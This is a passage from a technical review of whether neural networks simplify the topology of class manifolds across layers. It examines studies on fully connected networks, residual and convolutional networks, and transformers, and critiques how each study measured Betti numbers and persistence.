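The method also ignores the rank source, which Beshkov's theorem allows if the part of the class in each linear region is convex. That condition can't hold exactly for D-II or D-III. A shell curves around its cavity, so the part of the shell in any region that contains a patch of the inner surface is dented, however small the region. The same is true along the inner rim of a torus. The calculation still works because low rank is rare. Where the map has full rank, it merges no points within a region, so the shape of the class there doesn't matter. Beshkov notes that the convexity condition can be weakened in a similar way, to require only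 that each set of points merged within a region can shrink to a point.

His other evidence for convexity comes from MNIST. In four-layer networks, wider layers left fewer digit images in each region, and in the last two layers of the widest network every region held a single image. This can't confirm convexity, because a single point is convex whatever the shape of its class.

For now, the method is a way to test claims about small networks on simulated data. Beshkov developed it for ReLU networks, and it needs a good estimate of the topology of the input data, which nobody has for photographs. The number of linear programs can grow with the square of the sample size, and describing the regions takes too much computation when the inputs have many dimensions.

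### Following a loop from one layer to the next

All the curves so far count features separately at each layer. If a class has two loops at one layer and two at the next, the counts don't show whether they are the same loops. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) links the layers so that one can follow each feature from one layer to the next. A multilayer perceptron is a plain, fully connected network, the kind used in 2020.

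A simplicial map links one complex to the next. It sends corners to corners, edges to edges or points, triangles to triangles, edges or points, and so on. Each corner stands for an input, so the map follows that input's activation from layer to layer. A loop survives if the map sends it to a loop that isn't filled in.

Such a map exists only if points joined at one layer are still joined at the next. Paluzo-Hidalgo ensures this by working backwards from the output. Two points share an edge at a given layer only if they are close there, share an edge at the following layer, and end up in the same part of the output. This makes the complexes nested and means that pieces can merge but never split, so the construction rules out the impossible rises in β0 that occurred in the 2020 tanh curves.

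In his main example, the two classes are concentric circles, and he trains a sigmoid network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output to 100% accuracy. With linked layers, he finds that only one of the input's two long-lived loops continues into the hidden layer, where the other disappears and a new one appears. Ordinary persistent homology doesn't detect this change because it only shows that the input and the hidden layer have two long-lived loops each.

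The method can detect changes that counts alone would miss, but the theorems imply that this change was not real. The sigmoid is injective, and a matrix from two dimensions to three merges points only if its rank is below 2. With a lower rank, the first layer would flatten both circles onto a line, where they overlap, and the network couldn't have classified every point correctly. So both circles remained loops in the hidden layer. The apparent replacement of one loop by another must come from the finite sample and the scales, which Paluzo-Hidalgo set by hand to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three layers.

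Similarly, the linked complex has four pieces at the input, although there are only two circles. The two extra pieces together contain three of the 300 points. Linking the layers solves the problem of identity, but the result still depends on distance and scale.

Paluzo-Hidalgo also applied the method to 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rate and contractions, each with 21 measurements, which he sorted into normal and concerning patterns. In a network with four hidden layers, all the changes occurred in the first three. He took this as a sign that the network was larger than necessary, so he trained one with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, which reached an accuracy of 0.96. In that network, two loops continued from the input to the hidden layer and two new ones appeared. The data's true topology isn't known, so one can't say which of these changes were real.

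A smaller experiment shows how persistent homology can miss a feature that is still there. Shahidullah (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, trained networks with hidden layers of 10, 30 and 10 neurons to tell points on a twisted torus in four dimensions from random noise. The torus's loops were clear at the input, but their bars were much shorter in the first two layers, and the shape became unrecognisable in deeper ones. Similar features seemed to last longer with tanh than with ReLU.

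Yet the torus is only a two-dimensional surface, so tanh layers of these widths should keep all its points distinct, and its loops should survive all three hidden layers. Shahidullah measured clusters that an algorithm found in the activations, not the torus points themselves, and he attributes part of the failure to noise in those clusters. The clustering may therefore have contributed as much to the failure as stretching did. He calls none of the study's results conclusive.

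### Can complexity rise while the Betti numbers fall?

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021) report in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance* that topological complexity doesn't fall at every layer and often rises with training, which they say contradicts the 2020 result. Their data resemble D-I, but they measured complexity differently, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

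They don't count features at one scale. They use the whole barcode, which they turn into a persistence landscape. Each bar from a to b becomes a tent-shaped function, which is zero outside the bar and rises to half the bar's length in the middle:

f(t) = max(0, min(t − a, b − t))

At each scale t, the landscape ranks the heights of all the tents, so λₖ(t) is the k-th highest. Its norm is the square root of the sum of ∫ λₖ(t)² dt over all k. Wheeler and colleagues define topological complexity as this norm, and Ballester and colleagues use the term the same way in their survey. This quantity is different from ω, the sum of the Betti numbers.

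One can simplify the formula. Sorting the tents by height doesn't change the sum of their squares, and the square of a tent on a bar of length L has an integral of L³/12. So

norm = √(Σ L³ / 12)

where the sum runs over all the bars. Because of the cube, a few long bars matter far more than many short ones. Nine loops with bars of length 0.1 give a norm of about 0.027. A single loop with a bar of length 0.3 gives about 0.047. If a network removed eight holes and enlarged the ninth from the first state to the second, β1 would fall from 9 to 1 while this measure of complexity rose by 73%.

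The norm also depends on how Wheeler and colleagues rescale each layer. They divide Euclidean distances by the largest one in the cloud, so that every cloud has a diameter of 1. A layer might pull in one outlying arm of the class, halving the diameter, without changing the holes. Rescaling would then double the length of the holes' bars and multiply their contribution to the norm by about 2.8, even though no hole had appeared or disappeared.

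Their simulated data consist of nine discs inside a larger disc, as in D-I, but they measured the other class, the surrounding disc with its nine holes, for which the 2020 paper published no results. They computed only loops. They trained 100 ReLU networks, each with ten layers of fifteen neurons and an output layer of two, and saved the weights when training accuracy reached certain levels between 50% and 100%. The nine holes are visible in the landscapes of the early layers. The average norm doesn't fall steadily from layer to layer, and it departs further from a steady fall as accuracy increases.

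Differences between the landscapes at 55%, 70%, 85% and 99.999% accuracy were all statistically significant. The largest p-value was 0.016, from a test that shuffled the networks between accuracy levels 100,000 times. So training changes the barcodes, but the test doesn't show whether it changes the number of holes.

For MNIST they measured a different object again. They trained ten networks and computed the local homology of 2,000 digits from all ten classes together. Local homology describes how a point cloud branches around its centre, and they computed it by treating all the points beyond the median distance from the centre as one point. Each class seemed to settle along a line running outwards from the origin. Ten such lines, joined at the centre and at the outer point, form nine independent loops. Complexity can therefore rise in the last layers because the network has separated the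 classes, even if every class is a line with one piece and no holes.

The MNIST result is compatible with the 2020 claim because it isn't about the topology of any single class. The simulated result does conflict with the strong reading that complexity falls at every layer, but so did some of the 2020 curves, which rose before falling. The study doesn't establish whether the nine holes of class b disappear as the data passes through the network. Computing Betti numbers at each layer, preferably from quotient homology, would settle this.

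### Trained and untrained networks

None of these studies computes the Betti numbers of a class at every layer in both trained and untrained networks of the same shape. Paluzo-Hidalgo and Shahidullah analyse only trained networks, and Paluzo-Hidalgo leaves the course of training to future work. Two of the studies come closer.

Wheeler and colleagues' first snapshots are of nearly untrained networks. Accuracy starts at 50% on two classes, which is about what guessing would achieve, and at 20% on MNIST, where guessing gives about 10%. The norm they use to measure complexity tended to rise as training continued, the opposite of what we would expect if training simplified the data. But the norm can rise while holes disappear, so the trend doesn't show that training adds holes or preserves them.

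Beshkov compared the nested-sphere networks before and after training, then repeated the comparison with a different weight initialization. In both cases the number of overlapping regions tended to rise with training, while the volume they covered fell. The rise was statistically significant for the two- and three-dimensional spheres but not for the circles. It doesn't establish that training merged more of the data, because the linear regions also became smaller, so the same area of overlap could contain more of them, and Beshkov doesn't report the Betti numbers of the spheres before and after training.

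The missing experiment for D-I would simply pass the nine discs through randomly initialised networks with the 2020 architectures and compute β0 at each layer, using both graph geodesic distance and quotient homology. If the measured count fell about as much as in trained networks, stacking layers would be the main cause of the fall. If it stayed near 9, training would be the cause, and the quotient curves would show how much of its effect was real merging.

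## Does the fall appear in convolutional and residual networks?

Naitzat and colleagues measured only fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Many image classifiers use convolutional layers instead, and many also add each block's input to its output, which makes them residual networks. Several groups have reported falling topological curves in such networks. Some of these curves describe single images rather than classes. Others follow one class at a time, but they plot the total length of the bars in its barcode, which falls whenever the class's point cloud shrinks.

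### What can a residual block do?

A residual block computes

F(x) = x + f(x)

where f is a short stack of layers whose output has as many numbers as x. A residual network, or ResNet, is mostly a chain of such blocks.

Whether a block can merge points depends on how much f stretches distances. The Lipschitz constant L of f is the largest factor by which f multiplies the distance between two points. If L is below 1, f is a contraction and the block is injective, so it cannot merge points. Suppose F(x) = F(y). Then x − y = f(y) − f(x), so the distance between x and y is at most L times itself, which is possible only if x = y.

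Without a limit on L, a block can fold its input. Take a block on the number line with f(x) = −a·ReLU(x). It leaves negative numbers where they are and multiplies positive ones by 1 − a:

- If a is below 1, the positive numbers move closer together but stay distinct.
- If a = 1, every positive number collapses to 0.
- If a = 2, every positive x goes to −x, so F(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, and x and −x merge.

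With a = 2, a single block merges the intervals [−3, −2] and [2, 3] and sends [−1, 1] to [−1, 0]. A cut at −1.5 then separates the two classes.

Residual blocks can fold with other activation functions too. For example, the block x − 2·tanh(x) sends 0 and about ±1.91 to the same point. The argument that equal-width tanh and leaky ReLU networks almost always preserve topology therefore fails once a block adds its input back, so the activation function matters less for what a residual network can do.

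Convolutional networks can also merge points when they reduce the size of an image. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input, and each filter produces one channel of output. Pooling then replaces each small patch of a channel with its average or maximum. The patches (1, 3) and (2, 2) have the same average, so average pooling merges them. Striding moves the filter several pixels at a time, which leaves fewer positions in the output. Both operations discard information about images in general, but they don't necessarily merge images of the same class. A layer with 25,000 outputs still has more than enough dimensions to hold a class manifold of a few dozen dimensions without merging its points.

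### Invertible residual networks

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, built image classifiers in which every block is injective. They limited the spectral norm of each weight matrix in f, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh never increase distances, so f is a contraction if every matrix has a spectral norm below 1. During training, they rescaled any matrix whose estimated norm exceeded a chosen coefficient c. Instead of striding, they rearranged pixels into extra channels, which discards nothing.

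One can invert such a block by repeated substitution. Given the output y, one starts with the guess x = y and repeatedly replaces x with y − f(x). For example, the block x − ½ReLU(x) maps 2 to 1. Given the output 1, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, which converge to 2.

The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

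| Limit on the spectral norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 6.69 | 23.97 |
| c = 0.9 | 0.40 | 6.78 | 24.58 |
| c = 0.7 | 0.40 | 6.93 | 25.99 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.86 | 8.71 | 29.45 |

With c = 0.9, the network loses almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10, although none of its 54 blocks can change the Betti numbers of any class. The guarantee doesn't cover the last step, which reduces thousands of numbers to ten class scores. But a network can evidently classify photographs well without simplifying the topology of its classes from block to block.

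The measured Betti numbers might still fall in these networks. Behrmann and colleagues prove that a block multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. Each f in their convolutional networks contains three convolutional layers, so with c = 0.9 its L is at most about 0.73. A block can therefore shrink some distances to 27% of their original length. Over 54 blocks, the bound allows distances to shrink by a factor of more than 10³⁰. A network can thus squeeze separate pieces of a class so close together that no practical measurement could distinguish them.

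Ordinary ResNets have no such guarantee, and their behavior is less clear. Behrmann and colleagues tried to reconstruct the inputs of unconstrained ResNets by the same repeated substitution. This worked for networks trained on MNIST but failed for those trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They conclude that invertibility without a constraint is "unlikely, but possible".

The failed reconstructions are weak evidence of merging, because the procedure can fail on an invertible block. If f(x) = 2x, the block computes 3x, which can be inverted by dividing by 3. But for the output 3, the procedure gives 3, −3, 9, −15 and so on, and never settles on the correct input, 1. Behrmann and colleagues also point to the singular values of the trained networks as evidence that they aren't invertible. Even if they aren't, a network that merges some pairs of images need not merge two images of the same class.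 *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) looks for a weaker guarantee in ordinary ResNets, arguing that f can act as a contraction on the low-frequency part of an image (its broad patterns).

### The topology of single feature maps

The most extensive set of falling curves comes from Suresh, Abrol and colleagues (2023), in *On Characterizing the Evolution of Embedding Space of Neural Networks*. They used nine networks that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

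- VGG-16, a plain convolutional network
- ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152
- MobileNetV2, a small residual network whose layers alternate between wide and narrow
- DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201, in which later layers reuse the outputs of earlier ones

They ran these networks on test images from CIFAR-10, from STL-10, which also has ten classes but larger images, and from Aircraft, which has 102 classes of aeroplane.

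Suresh and colleagues avoided the heavy computation of the Vietoris–Rips complex by using cubical complexes, which suit data on a grid. A cubical complex keeps every cell whose value is at most a threshold η and joins neighbouring cells. If a 3-by-3 grid has the value 1 in the centre and 0 everywhere else, the complex for 0 ≤ η < 1 is a ring of eight cells, with β0 = 1 and β1 = 1. Once η reaches 1, the centre fills the hole. The calculation applies the threshold to the cell values and uses no distances between images.

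For each image, they took a layer's whole output as a three-dimensional grid, with width, height and channel as its axes. They added up the Betti numbers of this grid to get ω for the image, and then averaged over the N images in the data set:

Ω = (ω₁ + ω₂ + … + ω_N) / N

They chose the threshold so that every image had at least one piece, one loop and one cavity at the first layer.

Ω therefore describes the average feature map, not the shape of a class. If a network sent every cat photograph to the same intricate feature map, the class of cats would be a single point, but Ω would be high. If it sent each photograph to a map of one uniform shade, and the shades fell into several separate ranges, the class would have several pieces, but no map would add more than 1 to Ω. The formula doesn't use class labels, so shuffling them would leave every curve unchanged.

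Suresh and colleagues present their study as an extension of the 2020 work, and they find that Ω falls over the depth of every network they plot. But their result can neither confirm nor contradict the claim about class manifolds.

In their experiment on sample size, the ResNet-18 curve for Aircraft barely changed when they used 600 images instead of 3,300. They count this as a useful invariance of the topology, but Ω is an average over images, and the average of a random subset is usually close to the average of the whole. By contrast, removing four fifths of the points from a class point cloud can break up pieces and open or close holes.

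### Why does Ω fall?

Much of the fall in Ω could come from the shrinking feature maps, because Suresh and colleagues don't divide Ω by the number of cells. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 outputs about 3.2 million numbers and the last about 100,000. If both outputs were random noise with the same share of cells below the threshold, Ω would still fall roughly thirtyfold, because a smaller grid has room for fewer features.

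Their other observations fit this explanation. The fall isn't monotonic, and they note that the number of channels directly affects Ω. In the DenseNets, Ω drops sharply at the pooling layers between blocks. Changing the input size of MobileNetV2 from 96 to 260 pixels rescaled the curve but left its shape nearly the same.

Ω also levels off in the later blocks of the ResNets, and the flat stretch is longer in deeper networks. Suresh and colleagues suggest that these blocks are close to identity maps, and that extra depth stops helping beyond a certain point. But most of the extra blocks in the deeper ResNets are in one stage, where the output size is constant.

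| Stage | Numbers in each output | Blocks in ResNet-50 | Blocks in ResNet-101 | Blocks in ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 802,816 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 401,408 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 200,704 | 6 | 23 | 36 |
| 4 | 100,352 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

ResNet-152 has 34 more blocks than ResNet-50, and 30 of them are in stage 3. If Ω mostly follows the size of the grid, we would expect it to stay flat over many blocks there, even if each block changed the feature maps a great deal.

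Treating the channels as a spatial axis causes a further problem, because their order is arbitrary. Suppose four channels at one position have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. At a threshold of 0, the first two cells form one piece because they are neighbours. If we reorder the channels to give 0, 1, 0 and 1, the same two cells form two pieces. Reordering the later weights to match would leave the network's predictions the same, but Ω would change.

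The curves may still help predict accuracy, even if they don't describe the topology of a class. Suresh and colleagues fitted a polynomial to Ω across the layers and used its slope at the midpoint to predict how accurate a network would be after fine-tuning on new data. In 10 of the 14 settings they list, this slope correlated more strongly with accuracy than LEEP, an established measure, did.

Zhao and Zhang (2022), whose work Ballester and colleagues describe in their survey, tested untrained networks as well as trained ones, which the fully connected experiments did not do. They turned each channel of VGG-16 into a weighted graph and recorded the scale at which its first loop appeared. They then used entropy to measure how widely this scale varied among images of the same class. The entropy fell from layer to layer in networks trained on ImageNet but not in networks with random weights,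 so the fall is due to training. But the entropy measures how similar the loops in different images are, so it doesn't show whether the class itself has any.

### Clouds that mix the classes

Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, computed persistent homology on clouds of activations, but they pooled all ten classes of CIFAR-10. A layer with c channels gives a list of c numbers at each position, and for each image they kept only the list with the largest Euclidean length. Each point therefore represents the most strongly activated patch of an image.

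They built such clouds from batches of 1,000 test images at each convolutional layer of ResNet-18, then compared the layers' persistence diagrams. A persistence diagram plots each bar of a barcode as a point whose coordinates are the bar's start and end. The distances between diagrams formed a grid-like pattern, which earlier researchers had found with other measures and attributed to the residual architecture. The pattern was almost the same in 100 networks trained from different starting weights, with an average correlation of about 0.91.

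These distances show that the topology or scale of the cloud differs between layers, but not the direction of the change. The distance between a layer with ten loops and a layer with one is the same whichever comes first. Purvine and colleagues report no Betti numbers by layer, so their results can't show whether these numbers fell. They write that more work is needed to characterise the structures behind the distances.

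Their second method, Mapper, summarises a point cloud as a graph. It groups the points by overlapping ranges of a chosen quantity, here the length of the activation vector, and finds clusters within each range. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes that share points. Purvine and colleagues drew these graphs for 50,000 training images. At the last convolutional layer, nodes containing many classes were in the centre, and branches dominated by single classes extended outwards. The branches were less distinct in earlier layers. Graphs from the last layers of ResNet-18, AlexNet and two Inception networks showed similar branches for ten ImageNet classes.

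They measured the separation by giving each node a purity, equal to 1 divided by the number of classes in it, and purity generally rose with depth. This is good evidence that the classes separate, but classes can separate whether or not each one keeps its holes. *HOLE* (2025), which also applies persistent homology to activations, explicitly states that a loop describes the shape of one class's cloud and is independent of whether that class is separate from the others. For the same reason, Shaw and colleagues restricted their measurements to a single class.

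Pooling matters for *AdaBet* (2025) too. To choose which layers of a pretrained VGG-16 to retrain, it counts the loops in each layer's activations for a batch of images. Layers rank similarly by this count and by the accuracy gained from retraining each alone. But some of the loops may run through several classes, so the count doesn't give β1 for any one class.

### Clouds of one class

Magai and Ayzenberg (2022), in *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning*, followed the original experiment more closely by keeping the classes separate. They trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10: ResNet, SE-ResNet (which also learns how strongly to weight each channel), MobileNetV2 and VGG. They repeatedly drew 300 training images from each class, computed barcodes for pieces and loops after each block, and averaged the results over batches and over the ten classes.

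They summarised each barcode by the total length of its finite bars:

E⁰ = the sum of the lengths of the piece bars

E¹ = the sum of the lengths of the loop bars

Both totals fell with depth, and the fall grew larger as training went on. The fall began in the first blocks of ResNet but around the middle of MobileNetV2 and SE-ResNet. Early in training, the totals changed little from layer to layer, so the fall seems to be due mainly to training.

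E⁰ is the total length of the finite piece bars, which equals the length of the shortest tree of straight lines joining all the points. Its value depends on the lengths of these bars, because their number is always 299 for a cloud of 300 distinct points. If the class contracts to half its size, E⁰ and E¹ both halve, even though every piece and loop is still there. For example, the four corners of a unit square have an E⁰ of 3 and an E¹ of about 0.41. Halving the sides reduces these to 1.5 and about 0.21 but keeps the loop.

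Magai and Ayzenberg gave every block 128 channels to make the layers comparable. This removes the effect of width on distance, but a layer can still reduce distances by shrinking all its activations. They interpret the fall as a simplification of topology. In a follow-up paper, *Deep neural networks architectures from the perspective of manifold learning* (2023), Magai also interprets a fall in E⁰ as a sign that the classes are becoming more compact, which seems to me the better description.

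Magai criticises the 2020 study for counting features at a fixed scale and presents the totals as a way to avoid choosing a scale. The totals do avoid that choice, but they make the result depend on the size of the cloud, a dependence that graph geodesic distance had removed.

The barcodes also may not match the topology of the class at a given layer, because Magai and Ayzenberg applied global average pooling before computing distances. They replaced each channel by its average, so a block's output became a point with 128 coordinates. A cat on the left of a photograph and the same cat on the right can give almost the same averages even though their feature maps differ, so the averaging can merge points that the network has kept apart.

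The results hold across several data sets and activation functions. In the follow-up paper, Magai reports that the totals also fell in ResNet for photographs of house numbers and for ten classes of buildings, and that they did so in every class. They fell faster for house numbers, which Magai takes as a sign that these are easier for the network to classify. In a 101-layer ResNet, Magai and Ayzenberg report more simplification with ReLU and similar functions than with tanh or sigmoid, and they link this to better accuracy. They attribute ReLU's success to the fact that it isn't a homeomorphism. But residual blocks can also fold the data with tanh, so that explanation is weaker here than for the networks studied in 2020.

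Lower totals near the output also go with higher accuracy. The correlation between E⁰ and test accuracy was −0.92 as ResNet trained and −0.965 as SE-ResNet trained. Across 50 trained ResNets of three depths, the correlation was −0.9, but networks of the same depth clustered together, so depth may explain part of it. Tighter classes could also be easier to separate regardless of their Betti numbers.

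Magai and Ayzenberg also report the cloud's fractal dimension, which doesn't depend on the cloud's scale. It describes how E⁰ grows as one samples more points. If E⁰ grows in proportion to n^β for n points, the dimension is 1/(1 − β). For example, if four times as many points double E⁰, then β = ½ and the dimension is 2. Halving all distances halves E⁰ for every n, so β and the dimension stay the same.

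In the convolutional networks, this dimension rose towards the middle layers and then fell, so each class's cloud of points did not become steadily simpler in every respect. The estimates are rough in high dimensions. For example, the method gave about 47 for synthetic images with a dimension of 96. Dimension is also separate from topology, since a line segment and a solid ball have different dimensions but are both topologically trivial.

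### Has anyone tested the original claim?

Of these studies, only Magai and Ayzenberg's experiments and Magai's follow-up directly address how a class changes across the layers of a convolutional network, and they don't count Betti numbers. The evidence from Suresh and colleagues is less direct because they measured a different object, as is that from Purvine and colleagues, who asked a different question. *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024) also collects activations class by class, in VGG19 and several ResNets, as part of a comparison that includes transformers. There is good evidence that convolutional networks make classes more compact and separate them, but much less evidence that they remove pieces or holes.

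Invertible ResNets would make a useful control. One could train two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, limiting the spectral norms in one to make it invertible, and compute the Betti numbers of a single class after every block. In the invertible network, any measured fall before the final scores must be geometric or a sampling error. If the Betti numbers followed about the same course in both networks, their fall in the ordinary ResNet would not be evidence of merging. A much faster fall in the ordinary ResNet would make merging more plausible, although that network might just compress its classes more. Behrmann and colleagues have shown that both kinds of network reach almost the same accuracy, so accuracy would not confound the comparison.

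## Does the fall appear in transformers?

No one seems to have repeated the 2020 experiment in a transformer. Two arXiv searches on 5 December 2026 for work since 2024 found no such study. The closest studies are two comparisons of image classifiers that follow one class at a time, and neither found a steady fall through the blocks of a vision transformer. Both represent each image by a vector that starts out identical for every image, so their curves are hard to compare with the 2020 curves.

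### One vector per input

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Each block then updates all the tokens. In the attention step, every token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with the largest weights on the tokens that match it best. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately. A block therefore outputs a list of vectors. In ViT-Small/16, a standard vision transformer, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 197 tokens of 384 numbers each, or 75,648 numbers.

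A class point cloud needs one point per input, so researchers usually keep a single vector from the list. In image classifiers, they keep the class token, an extra token that corresponds to no image patch and from which the network computes its prediction. BERT, a language model often used to classify text, has a similar first token. Sentence-embedding models average all the tokens. For models that generate text, researchers keep the last token, because each token receives information only from earlier ones, so only the last can draw on the whole prompt.

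The choice affects which curves are possible. Before the first block, the class token is the same vector for every image. A class with nine pieces therefore starts as a single point, with β0 = 1, and can have up to nine pieces once the class token contains information from the patches. In the fully connected networks of 2020, the true β0 could never rise from one layer to the next, because each layer's activations determined the next layer's. A class token's next value also depends on the other tokens, so its β0 can rise. The last token has the same problem, since prompts of the same length that end in the same word start with the same last vector.

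Two texts with the same average at one layer can also have different averages at the next. For example, token values of (−1, 1) and (−2, 2) both average to 0, but applying ReLU to each token gives (0, 1) and (0, 2), which average to 0.5 and 1.

Using the full list of tokens would avoid these problems, because the list at one block determines the list at the next. The list's size is not much of an obstacle, since persistent homology needs only the distances between inputs. But the class-by-class studies so far have used the class token instead.

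### Can a transformer block merge points?

In many transformers, each step within a block has the form

F(X) = X + f(norm(X))

where X is the list of tokens, f is either attention or the small network, and norm is layer normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts a token's mean from each of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Without the learned part, it sends both (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) to about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so it merges them. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) gives the general result that the outputs lie on an ellipsoid. Vectors that differ only in length, such as (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2), also end up in the same place, or very nearly so if the software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

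Adding X back undoes this merging. If X and Y are different but norm(X) = norm(Y), then f gives the same result for both, so F(X) − F(Y) = X − Y, which isn't zero. The step can merge two lists of tokens only if they still differ after normalisation and the difference between f's outputs cancels the difference between the lists. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, so a transformer block can fold its input, as other residual blocks can. BERT normalises after the addition instead, so lists that its normalisation merges stay merged.

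Attention on its own can also merge inputs. With equal weights, the token values (0, 4) and (1, 3) both become (2, 2). Inputs can also merge before the first block, where ViT-Small/16 reduces each colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels from 768 numbers to 384. As with pooling in convolutional networks, this need not merge two images of the same class.

### Why injectivity on prompts doesn't settle the question

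In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that text-generating transformers almost surely send different prompts to different last-token vectors. They acknowledge that the components aren't injective as functions of continuous vectors, but their theorem concerns only the finite set of prompts up to a maximum length from a finite vocabulary.

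For two prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the last-token vector of s in a network with weights θ, and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. If the activation function is smooth enough (tanh and GELU are, but ReLU isn't), h is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which randomly drawn weights avoid with probability 1. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They also show that any finite number of gradient descent steps leaves the probability of a collision at zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once.

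Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs, they found no two last-token vectors within 10⁻⁶ of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They didn't divide these distances by the size of the cloud of vectors, so the increase doesn't show whether prompts move apart relative to that size.

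The theorem doesn't extend to a continuous class manifold. Suppose a one-neuron network computes (x − c)², where c is a random number. Two different inputs give the same output only if c is exactly halfway between them, which has probability zero for any finite set of inputs chosen in advance. Yet the function folds the number line at c. If c = 0.01, it sends the intervals [−3, −2] and [2, 3] to about [4.04, 9.06] and [3.96, 8.94], which overlap, so a class with two pieces becomes one with a single piece. In a sample of a thousand points from the class, almost surely no two would have the same output.

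*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that transformers with random weights are almost surely injective at each layer on a countably infinite set of inputs. That doesn't imply they are injective on a continuous space either. For a random real number c, (x − c)² is almost surely injective on the fractions, which are countable and lie arbitrarily close to every real number, but it isn't injective on the real line. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also treats each layer separately, but on finite sets of prompts.

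For text, the theorem settles the true Betti numbers trivially. A class of a million texts is a million separate points, and an injective map keeps them separate through every layer. A claim that a language model simplifies such a class can therefore only be about Betti numbers measured at some scale, unless one assumes that the texts come from a continuous manifold. Images with whole-number pixel values also form a finite set, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave extending their proof to vision transformers as an open problem.

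### Four image networks, class by class

The most detailed class-by-class comparison is a 2024 thesis by Paweł Świder, *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*. He used CIFAR-100, which has 500 training and 100 test images for each of its 100 classes. He trained VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet50 from scratch, but fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer because transformers need more data.

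Świder collected activations at four convolutional layers of VGG19, at selected residual blocks in the four stages of each ResNet, and from the class token at transformer blocks up to block 11. He rescaled each image's activation vector to mean zero and variance one. He then removed outliers with the local outlier factor, a method also used in 2020, which discards points whose surroundings are much sparser than their neighbours'. He computed persistent homology for each class up to dimension two (cavities), using Euclidean distance.

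He counted every bar of each type in a barcode, however short, rather than using Betti numbers, because Betti numbers describe only one scale. The table shows how the loops changed with depth and how long the bars for loops or cavities typically were.

| Network | Number of loop bars | Typical length of bars |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Rises between the 4th and 8th convolutional layers, then stays at a similar level | Increases for loops |
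| ResNet18 | Rises after stage 1 and more sharply in stage 4 | Increases for loops |
| ResNet50 | Rises slowly, then faster in stage 4 | Steady for loops and cavities |
| Vision transformer | Rises up to block 4, stays near 500 until block 8, falls to about 300 by block 11 | Increases for cavities |

Świder concludes that, contrary to the 2020 finding, topology does not simplify in the ResNets or the transformer. This fits his counts for the ResNets, but it fits those for the transformer less well, because the number of loops there drops by about 40% over the last three blocks and the number of cavities also falls towards the end.

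Outlier removal probably doesn't explain the drop. Świder found about ten outliers in most classes at block 11, but more than 50 in some. In his tests on VGG19 and ResNet18, the number of bars grew at most roughly with the square of the number of images. If the growth were quadratic, a class of 500 images would lose about 4% of its loops when 10 images were removed, and about 19% when 50 were removed.

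The rise in the early blocks may come from the choice to use the class token. The cavities in those blocks vanish at very small scales, and these scales grow with depth. One would expect this if the class tokens of different images began as one vector and gradually spread out.

A bigger difficulty is that the number of bars isn't a Betti number. Random points from a solid disc produce many short loop bars, although the disc has no loop, and Świder notes that most of the loops he counted were short-lived. Suppose one layer has 300 loop bars that all cross some scale ε, and the next has 500 shorter bars that don't cross it. The measured β1 at ε falls from 300 to 0 even though the number of bars rises. His results therefore don't contradict the 2020 curves, and recomputing β1 from the same barcodes at fixed scales would allow a closer comparison.

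The lengths of the piece bars are more useful than their number, which depends only on the number of points. In ResNet50, their average length stayed roughly constant with depth. Magai and Ayzenberg had found that their total length fell in ResNets, but they had not rescaled the activation vectors. The two results are consistent if the fall came mostly from activations shrinking. The studies used different data sets and different ways of turning activations into vectors, so this comparison is only suggestive.

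Świder also compared trained networks with untrained ones, which is rare in this literature. For ResNet50 and the vision transformer, he computed persistence diagrams with random weights, with pre-trained weights, and after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. He compared the diagrams using the bottleneck distance, which is the largest mismatch after pairing the features of two diagrams as closely as possible. Short-lived features may be left unpaired, but each one still counts as a mismatch.

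Near the input, the diagrams of the pre-trained and fine-tuned networks were similar, and both differed from those of the untrained network. In the middle and later layers, the fine-tuned network's diagrams diverged from the pre-trained network's. Training thus changes the diagrams of a class in a transformer, but the bottleneck distance measures only how much two diagrams differ, so it can't show whether training makes them simpler.

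### Does attention explain the difference?

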